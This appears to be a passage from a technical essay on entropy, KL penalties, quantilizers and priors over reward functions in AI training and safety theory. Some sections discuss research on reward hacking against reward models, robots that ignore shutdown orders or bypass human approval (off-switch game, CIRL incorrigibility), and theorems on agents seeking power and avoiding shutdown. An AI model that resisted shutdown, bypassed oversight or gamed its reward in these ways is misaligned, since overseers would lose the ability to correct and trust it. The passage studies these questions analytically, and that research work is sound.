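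where a and b depend on the model and the training data. If the curve continues to hold, accuracy can't rise above b − a, its value when the entropy reaches zero. For one family of models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

Entropy falls when training reinforces tokens that are already probable. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.33 nats. Raising the likelier token to 0.95 lowers the entropy to 0.20, while raising the rarer one to 0.2 increases it to 0.50. Successful answers consist mostly of tokens that the model already favoured, so entropy usually falls. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the resulting feedback loop, in which a model with lower entropy finds fewer new solutions and training then reinforces an even narrower set.

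Cui and colleagues report that simple entropy bonuses don't solve the problem. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes this to the huge number of possible actions and the length of the answers. For example, a model that is certain of its next token can gain 0.17 nats of entropy by spreading 1% of its probability over 100,000 useless tokens. If it does this at every token of a 1,000-token answer, the chance that the answer contains no useless tokens is about 1 in 23,000.

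Cui and colleagues instead restrict updates on the few tokens that reduce entropy most. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to their code, the better of their two methods raised average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

An entropy bonus can work if its weight changes during training. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, strengthened the bonus whenever entropy fell below its starting level and weakened it otherwise. Accuracy on a mathematics competition kept rising and overtook that of a model trained without the bonus, so models can improve without losing entropy. They also found that ordinary training made the model more confident in both correct and incorrect answers, and narrowed the difference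 in confidence between the two. A positive bonus reduced this overconfidence, and a negative one made it worse.

### Variety in wording and variety in strategy

A model that solves a problem in one way but can phrase the solution in 1,000 equally likely ways has 6.9 nats of entropy over texts and none over strategies. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, separate the two. They also separate successful from failed attempts, using the identity

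H(Y) = H(S) + p H(Y|success) + (1 − p) H(Y|failure),

where Y is the complete answer, S records whether it succeeds and p is the probability of success. Total entropy can therefore fall because the model fails less often, which is good, or because it has abandoned some correct strategies.

They trained models of two sizes with six methods, all variants of an algorithm that reinforces answers scoring above the average for their problem. These are the results for the larger model, apart from one method whose training run broke down:

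| Training method | Maths problems solved by the model's top answer | Solved at least once in 64 attempts | Variety of correct strategies, relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
| GRPO | 71.8% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| DAPO | 77.2% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| KL-Cov | 68.6% | 94.0% | 92.3% |
| EP-GRPO | 73.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| GTPO | 71.0% | 89.6% | 85.9% |

Token entropy did not predict which method was most accurate. GTPO drove it almost to zero early in training, yet was about as accurate as GRPO. Methods that kept more strategies solved more problems given 64 attempts, but this pattern is based on only five or six models of each size, each trained once.

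The experiment also suggests why a bonus on token entropy is imprecise. On questions that a model got right only some of the time, token entropy was higher in the failed attempts for all 12 models, and the difference was clear for 10. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) proposes rewarding variety only among answers that the checker accepts. Rewarding a variety of strategies still requires deciding when two solutions use the same one. Yu and colleagues used a fixed classification that people had audited.

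### Engineering tool or safety argument

A developer who adds an entropy bonus to get a better robot or maths model can justify it by comparing systems trained with and without the bonus on the task that counts, even if the temperature has no deeper justification and the scale of the actions is arbitrary. Better results don't show why the bonus works, though. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* describes a small model whose score on a maths benchmark improved by 27.4% through entropy bonuses alone, with no reward for correct answers. The bonus can't have helped that model discover which solutions were correct, because nothing in its training distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones.

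People sometimes rely on an entropy bonus for safety in situations they can't test, for instance by claiming that an agent that spreads its choices will do less harm if its reward function is wrong. It then matters where the bonus's settings come from. The designer chooses the temperature or the entropy target, and no known average determines either. The base measure depends on how the actions are scaled, which construction steps are used or which tokens are listed, and programmers pick these for convenience.

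Most uses of maximum entropy lack a worst-case defence that covers actions. Eysenbach and Levine's theorem supplies one, but the defence applies to reward functions that underrate actions, and it assumes that the agent keeps acting at random. Developers often switch off the randomness after training by having the agent always take its most probable action, which lowers the guarantee from 2.31 to 2 in the example with A and B.

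Leaving the randomness on is also risky. At a temperature of 1, an agent choosing between two options whose values differ by 5 units picks the lower-valued one about 0.67% of the time. If that option is dangerous and the choice comes up 1,000 times, the agent will almost certainly pick it at least once. The designer can prevent this with a penalty much larger than the temperature, but only for dangers they have thought of.

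## Keeping a trained model close to a reference model

An entropy bonus rewards a language model for spreading its probability over all possible texts, most of which are nonsense. Developers who train a model on people's ratings more often penalise it for departing from a reference model, usually a copy saved before this stage of training. The penalty is proportional to the relative entropy, or KL divergence, of the trained model from the reference. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the method comes from control theory, and researchers adopted it for language models in 2019.

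### The optimum

Let π_ref(y) be the probability that the reference model gives to a response y, and r(y) the reward for that response. The developer chooses a weight β, and the trained model π maximises

E[r(y)] − β D(π‖π_ref).

To find the best π, define

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

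β log Z − β D(π‖π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the only optimum.

For example, suppose a reference model answers a question with a popular misconception 90% of the time and correctly 10% of the time. The reward is 0 for the misconception and 1 for the correct answer. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the weight of the correct answer by e² ≈ 7.39, so its probability becomes 0.739/(0.9 + 0.739), or about 0.45. The optimally trained model still repeats the misconception 55% of the time. With β = 0.1, it would do so 0.04% of the time.

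This is the maximum-entropy rule with the reference model as the base measure. The general solution for a base measure q was p(x) ∝ q(x) exp(λ·f(x)), and here f is the reward and λ is 1/β. Of all models with an average reward of 0.45, π\* is the closest to the reference. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows the same connection by splitting the penalty in two:

−D(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π_ref(y).

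The first part is an entropy bonus, and the second rewards responses to which the reference model assigns high probability. If the reference were uniform, only the entropy bonus would have an effect, and the correct answer would have a probability of 0.88. The developer chooses β, just as they would choose the temperature of an entropy bonus, and this choice determines the average reward.

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the formula in reverse. Because log Z is the same for every response to a prompt, it cancels when one compares two of them:

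r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β log(π\*(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − β log(π\*(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)).

Developers put this difference into the Bradley–Terry model and train the language model to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, so they don't need a separate reward model. If people prefer the correct answer to the misconception 73% of the time, the difference in reward is 1, and with β = 0.5 the optimum is again 0.45.

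### Reward as evidence

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as a prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the strength of the evidence for each response, and π\* as the posterior. In the example, the prior odds of the correct answer are 1 to 9 and the evidence favours it by 7.39 to 1, so the posterior odds are about 0.82 to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same equivalence for agents that take many steps.

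Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why developers need the penalty. A model that only maximises reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward function is perfect, so someone who asked it for a story would get the same story every time. They argue that the method succeeds because it keeps the model close to a target distribution. They point out that maximising reward without the penalty produces degenerate text, while a related method that approaches a target distribution without maximising reward works about as well.

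The analogy with Bayes's theorem is weaker for β. The strength of ordinary evidence depends on how the evidence arose. But if a developer halves β from 0.5 to 0.25, the evidence for the correct answer rises from 7.39:1 to 55:1, although nobody has learned anything. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on such settings.

The Bayesian reading is exact for strict rules. If a chatbot must never swear, ordinary conditioning discards every response that contains a swear word and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. A model rewarded 1 for an acceptable response and 0 for any other approaches the conditioned distribution as β shrinks towards zero.

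### What the reference model contributes

The penalty is a relative entropy, so relabelling the outputs doesn't change it. Unlike an entropy bonus, it also doesn't favour ideas that can be phrased in more ways. If the reference model gives two ideas the same total probability and every phrasing earns the same reward, the ideas remain equally probable after training.

The result now depends on the reference model, and there are reasons to trust that model for some purposes. A known process produced it, and its probabilities are largely estimates of how often people write things, so it is a good guide to what counts as fluent text. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 1.3 billion parameters that failed to write natural sentences when trained with an entropy bonus alone. Its perplexity, roughly the number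 of equally likely tokens it was choosing between at each step, was 2,344, compared with about 7 for a model trained with a KL penalty. The difference was much smaller for a model with 7 billion parameters, at 7.2 compared with 5.5.

Developers usually train the reward model on people's comparisons of the reference model's responses, so its scores are most reliable for similar responses. This gives developers another reason to keep the trained model close to the reference model.

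Staying close may also help preserve a model's existing abilities. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the KL divergence between a model before and after training, measured on the new task, reliably predicted how much its performance on other tasks declined. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets. Both papers measured D(π_ref‖π), whereas the usual penalty is D(π‖π_ref), so their results support staying close in general more than this particular penalty.

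The reference model's probabilities don't measure how true or desirable an answer is. If it gives one answer nine times as often as another, the rarer answer needs an extra reward of β ln 9 to become equally likely, or about 1.1 units at β = 0.5. The penalty preserves both good grammar and common misconceptions, so the reward has to distinguish between them.

### Minority preferences

Xiao and colleagues argue that the reference model's biases can erase minority opinions even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Suppose 60% of people prefer coffee to tea, so the Bradley–Terry reward for coffee is ln 1.5 higher than the reward for tea. With β = 1, the trained model's odds of suggesting coffee are the reference model's odds multiplied by 1.5. If the reference model suggests coffee 95% of the time, the trained model suggests tea only 3.4% of the time. If the reference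 model suggests tea 95% of the time, the trained model suggests coffee, the majority's favourite, only 7.3% of the time.

In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the model practically ignores one side. When they sampled pairs of responses, the reference model usually gave one of the two almost all of their combined probability. They suspect this is because the responses differ in length, since every extra token makes a text less probable. But this doesn't show that the model's probabilities for opinions are equally lopsided, because two texts can have very different probabilities even if the opinions they express are equally probable when summed over all phrasings.

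To match people's preferences exactly, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus at a temperature of 1, which makes the probability of each response proportional to exp(r(y)). They prove that, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, no other penalty achieves this. Because the plain entropy bonus produced unnatural text, their working version applies it only to responses to which the reference model assigns enough probability and keeps the KL penalty for the rest.

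This reduced the mismatch between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for the larger model and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller one. The larger model's average response also grew from 108 to 254 tokens, as expected if the bonus favours answers that can be phrased in more ways. The working version therefore reduces the reference model's influence by bringing back some dependence on how many texts express an idea.

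*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the reward term instead, and argues that the KL penalty only works against it. Both diagnoses can be right at different values of β, because a large β preserves the reference model's biases while a small one exaggerates the majority's preference. For example, with a reference model evenly split between coffee and tea, β = 1 reproduces the 60–40 split, but β = 0.1 reduces tea to 1.7%.

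Developers also have to decide whether to match preferences at all. Xiao and colleagues want preference matching only for questions without a single correct answer. If 40% of people prefer the misconception in the earlier example, a model that repeats it 40% of the time matches people's preferences, but that doesn't make the model better.

### Rare responses with enormous scores

Developers also hope that the penalty will limit the damage from errors in the reward model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as the true value of a response plus an error, and proves that the penalty can fail if the error is heavy-tailed. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

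Suppose the chance that a response from the reference model scores above t is 1/t³, for any t above 1. One response in a billion then scores above 1,000. A model that produced such responses 1% of the time and otherwise copied the reference would raise its average score by about 15, with a relative entropy of only 0.15 nats. It could get the same gain with 0.0003 nats by producing responses that score above a million once in 100,000 responses. If these high scores are errors, none of the gain is real, and almost all the model's responses are as good as before. If scores instead had an exponential tail and a mean of 1, the same gain would require at least 12.2 nats.

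The formula for π\* also breaks down here. With a heavy-tailed reward, Z is infinite for every β, so the objective has no optimum.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 responses written by a chat model were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light tails, though the evidence from random tokens was less clear for one of the reward models. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but the best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the reference model and raise the average score by only about 0.02. They couldn't search every sequence, and future rewards may be heavy-tailed, as the profits of an agent that trades shares would be.

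A developer can prevent this failure by capping the reward, but a trading agent trained on a capped reward would not distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. Kwa and colleagues also note that training might not find the harmful policies, because other policies can earn high scores.

Light-tailed errors are not enough for safety. If they are also independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, the optimal model's true value grows without limit as β shrinks, but errors are probably not independent. Suppose a reward model scores excellent and terrible responses accurately but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre responses. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why earlier experiments found that true quality fell under heavy optimisation,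 even though reward models seem to be light-tailed.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes earlier evidence that an explicit KL penalty raised the reward model's score, but not true quality, at the same KL divergence. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models to satisfy a language-model judge, with KL penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. Evaluation by a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every weight. These results are evidence against relying on the penalty to make up for a poor reward model.

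### Other ways to measure distance

Relative entropy averages the logarithm of the factor by which each response's probability has risen, so even a huge rise adds little if the response remains rare. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which caps the rise instead. It ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of a reference distribution, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was in that distribution.

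As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, quantilizing limits harm that the designer hasn't foreseen. However harmful each action is, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of the reference distribution causes at most 10 times the expected harm of sampling from that distribution directly. A disaster with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference distribution therefore has at most a one-in-100,000 chance under the quantilizer. Quantilizers have the highest expected utility of any method with this guarantee, which gives a worst-case justification for using them to choose actions.

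The guarantee depends on the quality of the reference distribution, and it weakens over repeated choices. An agent that picks independently from the top half of its options ten times can make a particular sequence of choices 1,024 times as probable as under the reference distribution. A cap also limits what the agent can achieve. If a brilliant plan appears in the reference distribution once in a million times, the agent can choose it reliably only if q is one in a million, and the guarantee then allows the expected harm to rise a millionfold.

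Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = E[π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1],

where the average is over the trained model's behaviour. It averages the ratio of the probabilities instead of the logarithm of that ratio.

| Change from the reference model | KL divergence (nats) | Largest rise in probability | Chi-squared divergence |
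|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer goes from 10% to 45% | 0.41 | 4.5 times | 1.4 |
| Scores above 1,000 go from 1 in a billion to 1% | 0.15 | 10 million times | 100,000 |
| Scores above a million go from 1 in 10¹⁸ to 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10¹³ times | 100 million |

Correcting the misconception is the largest of these changes by KL divergence but by far the smallest by the other two measures. Relabelling the responses changes none of the three measures, so invariance to relabelling is no reason to prefer KL divergence. The consistency argument for relative entropy is about revising beliefs and doesn't cover how much harm a policy might do.

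Laidlaw and colleagues derive their penalty from a guarantee. Suppose the reward used in training has a correlation of ρ with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. If one measures each gain in standard deviations of the corresponding reward, then

true gain ≥ (measured gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)) / ρ.

In the table's second row, the measured gain is about 17 standard deviations. Even with ρ = 0.9, the term subtracted from it is 138, so the penalty would deter this change. A policy that makes the right-hand side positive must improve the true reward, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a policy exists. Developers can also use the theorem to set the penalty's weight from ρ, which they could estimate by carefully rating a sample of the reference policy's behaviour.

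The guarantee requires comparing how often the two policies visit each state, as well as which actions they take there. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the training reward gave too much weight to saving money on insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step took almost the same actions as the reference policy, but over time the patient's blood sugar went far outside the healthy range.

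| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chat | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The table shows the true reward, and higher is better. Any of these penalties was far better than none. The new one clearly beat the KL penalty on insulin dosing and pandemic policy, but in chat its lead was smaller than the variation between training runs. In chat, a response counts as a single action, so penalising states makes no difference, though it could for agents that act over many turns. The experimenters chose the best of several weights for each penalty by looking at the true reward, which developers can't do when the true reward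 is unknown. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this work with methods designed for the worst case.

### Training with a small penalty or none

In 2019 developers adjusted β automatically during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on training language models, says in *Lecture 10* that most developers now use a small fixed β, and that many who train reasoning models on automatically checked answers use no KL penalty. GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models released in 2026, were trained without one. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength varies by subject, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

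One reason to omit the penalty is that an automatic checker is harder to exploit than a reward model. Another is that the penalty discourages new strategies. If the reference model uses a strategy once in a million times, a model that uses it every time has a divergence of ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, from the reference. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the gain in reward exceeds the penalty only if β, the penalty's weight, is below about 0.07. *CARE-RFT* (2026) found that models improved more at mathematics without the penalty, but that the penalty helped them stay factual and judge how confident to be. Lambert and colleagues found, in an experiment with agents that operate a computer terminal, that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out.

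Developers of such agents now worry more about a different kind of drift, between the model being updated and the copy that generates its training data. The two may differ slightly, and agents can take dozens of turns on a task, so developers limit how far the model moves from that copy. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that a standard algorithm collapsed without a penalty of this kind when rewards were rare. Because the copy changes as training proceeds, the penalty limits each update but not the total distance from the original model.

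With a very small β, the optimum keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among the answers that pass the check. When β is exactly zero, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out, the reference model drops out of the objective, and every mixture of passing answers is equally good. That includes answers that pass by exploiting a flaw in the checker. *RL's Razor* found that, in practice, reinforcement learning tends to reach solutions close to the starting model even without a penalty. A developer who relies on this tendency still uses the starting model as a base measure, but no longer controls how much weight it gets.

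## Priors over reward functions

Staying close to a reference model is meant to limit the damage from a wrong reward function. Another approach is to build an agent that treats its reward function as possibly wrong, which gives it a reason to accept correction. Such an agent needs a prior over the reward functions people might want it to follow, which describes its ignorance about people. Researchers also need a prior to predict what an agent with an unknown goal will do, and that prior describes their own ignorance about the agent. It is tempting in both cases to make the prior as spread out as possible.

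### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that wants to benefit a human but doesn't know exactly what she wants. The robot is considering an action worth U to her and has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing its off switch, which earns U. It can switch itself off, which earns 0. Or it can tell her the plan and wait for her to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

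Let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action worth U. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

A perfectly rational human allows the action exactly when U is positive. Waiting is then never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

For example, suppose the robot gives a 60% probability to U = 10 and 40% to U = −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average and waiting for a rational human is worth 6, so Δ is 4. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting if e is below 40%. For a robot that is 99% sure the action is good, the limit is 1%. When the possible gain and loss are equal, a robot that would otherwise act should wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch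 Game* (2017) allows any belief about U and likewise makes deference depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the human.

A robot's incentive to defer depends on the expected loss that the human's decision could prevent, so more entropy doesn't always mean more deference. A robot whose belief is spread evenly over 1,000 values between 1 and 2 has almost 10 bits of entropy but gains nothing by waiting for the human, because every value is positive. A robot that is evenly split between −10 and 10 has only 1 bit of entropy but gains 5 units by waiting.

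Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn designers against making the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot with the same beliefs about each of 100 actions has no reason to propose one over another. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior, and excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge the limitation that the robot's only source of information is the human's decision. If it could learn the human's preferences in some other way, it might disable the off switch, learn them, and then decide for itself.

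### When the robot's model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which a programming error removes a robot's incentive to obey. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In one example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the robot correctly considers both equally likely. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has reversed a sign, so that the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

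The faulty robot always takes the risky action and ignores orders to shut down, because it calculates that the action is worth at least 2 for every value of θ. It does this even though its uncertainty about θ is correct. In 5% of cases the error coincides with θ = 1, and the loss is 50 units. This makes the average loss 2.5, and since the game never yields more than 2, no strategy gives the human a positive expected reward.

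Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same trouble. Suppose the formula is right, and the robot assumes that the human orders a shutdown 99.5% of the time if θ = 1 and 0.5% of the time, by mistake, if θ = 0. An order multiplies the odds of θ = 1 by 199. Continuing is worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1, so the robot obeys only if the updated odds of θ = 1 are above 0.04. If its prior probability for θ = 1 was below about 1 in 5,000, it treats the order as a mistake and continues.

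Hard-coding the robot to obey shutdown orders raises the human's expected reward in the first example to 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the situations in which the order works if it can. Carey recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that the robot has no incentive to remove, which seems more realistic than relying on an error-free prior. *Corrigibility Transformation* adds that the off-switch result applies only to an agent already trying to serve the human, whereas its own method can be applied to any goal.

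### When the human knows less than the robot

Even a correct prior and a rational human may not be enough. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, consider an assistant that writes code to delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both of them:

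| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Human has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Human has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human should refuse when she has version 1.0 and agree when she has version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to 1.75.

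Giving the human more information can reduce deference further. In a variant with three versions, letting her see the full version number instead of only the first digit raises the best average payoff from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant then asks about only one type of code instead of both. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if it knows nothing useful that the human doesn't, or if it can tell her everything it has observed.

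In these examples, the assistant bypasses the human because doing so gives her a higher payoff in the table. This is harmful only if the payoffs omit something she cares about, but guarding against such omissions is one of the main reasons to have an off switch. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that its separate safety values are enough to make the assistant defer to the human in an adapted version of this game.

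Other recent work also treats uncertainty as only part of the answer. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that an agent might not value learning, or might fail to learn people's actual preferences. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot facing an imperfectly rational human will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, and asks whether designers could build priors that favour deferring. They probably could, but they would be choosing such a prior for its effects, and a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants is less useful. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds two requirements: incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked, and non-Archimedean utilities, which can put one consideration above any amount of another. Clark (2026),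 in *The Veto Variable*, argues that an agent that treats its goal as settled has a reason to weaken human oversight, and accepts that a well-calibrated agent uncertain of its goal would rather defer to a rational human.

### Three end states and two doors

The second kind of prior describes what an agent might want. Suppose an agent faces two doors, where the left leads to one end state and the right leads to two, and the agent stays forever in the end state it picks. A researcher who knows nothing about the agent's goal draws each end state's reward independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* calls this the maximum-entropy distribution. Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so a patient agent goes right with probability ⅔.

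| What receives an independent reward | Probability of going right |
|---|---|
| The three end states | ⅔ |
| Four end states, after splitting one on the right | ¾ |
| Four end states, after splitting the one on the left | ½ |
| The two doors | ½ |

The last row also describes an agent with a discount factor of 0, which cares only about the reward in the next state.

These results depend little on the uniform distribution, since any continuous distribution would give the same probabilities if the rewards were drawn independently from it. They depend far more on which states the researcher lists. If the agent can stand in any of 1,000 places behind the left door and the researcher lists each one, the agent goes right only 0.2% of the time.

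Part of this dependence reflects a real difference in what the agent can control. Splitting an end state on the right raises the probability to ¾ only if the agent can choose between the two halves. If a coin toss decides between them, the probability falls slightly, to 0.65. But the world doesn't determine which of the differences an agent controls should receive separate rewards.

The paper's measure of power, based on average optimal value, has the same sensitivity. With uniformly distributed rewards, a position from which the agent can choose among k permanent end states has power k/(k + 1), which is ½ for one end state, ⅔ for two and ¾ for three.

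### Counting permutations instead of choosing a prior

Turner and colleagues' main theorems do not rely on a single prior. If a reward function gives the three end states rewards of 5, 3 and 1, these rewards can be assigned to the states in six ways, four of which put the highest reward on the right. The general proof pairs each reward function that favours going left with one that favours going right, by swapping the left end state's reward with that of an end state on the right. At least half of any reward function's permutations therefore favour going right. The same holds for distributions over reward functions, including ones that are neither uniform nor independent.

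The theorems apply to any choice in which one set of options contains a copy of another. Designers often model shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave, while an agent that stays on can reach many others. Therefore, for most permutations of any reward function, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward avoids shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the argument to agents that are not optimal, as long as changing a parameter can redirect their choices. In a toy example, an agent picks A if its parameter is 1 and B if it is any whole number from 2 to 6, so five of the six settings lead to B.

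"Most" still means that each permutation counts equally, which is the principle of indifference applied to permutations. Turner and colleagues say so in a footnote, and add that some permutations may be likelier than others because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Turner's thesis suggests that, since most goals conflict with ours, an agent "would very probably resist correction". This inference depends on weighting the permutations equally. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her could not easily have had the opposite values, however many harmful alternatives one lists. This is a good objection to treating the count as a probability for a trained system, though how far training narrows the possible goals is a separate question.

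The count also depends on the list of states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent can only do harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it and never leaving. Either this gives designers an easy way to make agents safe, or a sensible agent would value all the Dreamland states alike. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, in the original count as well as in this one.

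Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes only that permuting the utilities of outcomes doesn't change a utility function's probability, that no utility function is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. If one option lets an agent with such a random goal bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that another does, and some more besides, the agent is more likely to choose the first. This holds for every prior that meets these conditions, but real options are rarely related in this way.

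In other cases, the predicted choice depends on the prior. Suppose there are four outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it give one outcome a probability of ½ and leaves the others with ⅙ each. An agent that is happy with everything except one outcome gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and ⅚ from the second. An agent that wants only one outcome gets ⅓ and ½. A prior concentrated on the first type of agent therefore predicts the first option, and a prior concentrated on the second type predicts the second, even if both priors treat the four outcomes symmetrically. If the utilities are independent and uniformly distributed, the agent is equally likely to choose either option. Tarsney concludes that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown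 goals will choose, but that most of them would still be tempted by nearly absolute power.

### What a uniform distribution over rewards assumes

A uniform distribution over reward tables, which list a reward for every state, doesn't make all behaviours equally likely to be optimal. Suppose an agent in one of two rooms can stay or move at each step. It could stay where it is for ever, move once and then stay, or keep alternating. If the rooms' rewards are independent and uniform, the first two behaviours each have a ½ probability of being optimal, and alternating has a probability of 0 because staying in the better room earns more. A uniform distribution over the three behaviours would give alternating a probability of ⅓.

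A prior over rewards can also be uniform over preferences in more than one sense. Suppose an agent can have the second-best of three outcomes for certain or toss a coin between the best and the worst. If rewards are uniform, it prefers the certain outcome half the time. If the square roots of the rewards are uniform instead, all six rankings of the outcomes remain equally likely, but it prefers the certain outcome only 38% of the time. As with the sizes of the factory's cubes, the distribution of attitudes to risk depends on which quantity is assumed to be uniform.

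The assumption of independence is even stronger. Suppose a vase is intact in 1,000 states and broken in 1,000 others. With independent uniform rewards, the average reward is close to ½ in both groups, and the chance that the two averages differ by more than 0.1 is less than one in ten trillion. A prior meant to express complete ignorance thus makes it practically certain that the agent has no general preference about the vase. This is a poor prior for what people want, because their goals usually concern features that many states share.

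The only constraint is the range of the rewards, which is a convention. No symmetry makes the listed states interchangeable to a designer who cares what happens in them. The counting defence would require a process that assigns rewards at random.

### Learned priors, simple rewards and worst-case regret

The most direct alternative is to estimate the prior from data. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a designer who knows from market research how much customers value an action. Suppose this value has a variance of 1 across customers, and each customer gives their robot an estimate of it with an error variance of 1. The robot should then move halfway from the population average to the estimate, which reduces the variance of its belief to 0.5. If the designer exaggerates the error variance to 9 to make the robot more deferential, the robot moves only a tenth of the way and learns little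 about its own customer. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise update a prior using an expert's actions. Learned priors are the best option for familiar decisions, but they provide little information about rewards in situations no customer has faced.

Another option is to favour simple reward functions. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell added a penalty proportional to the total size of the rewards, which favours functions that are zero in most states. The penalty is equivalent to a prior proportional to exp(−λΣ|R(s)|). This prior is the maximum-entropy distribution if one knows the average size of the rewards. It treats all states alike, so the agent still goes right with probability ⅔.

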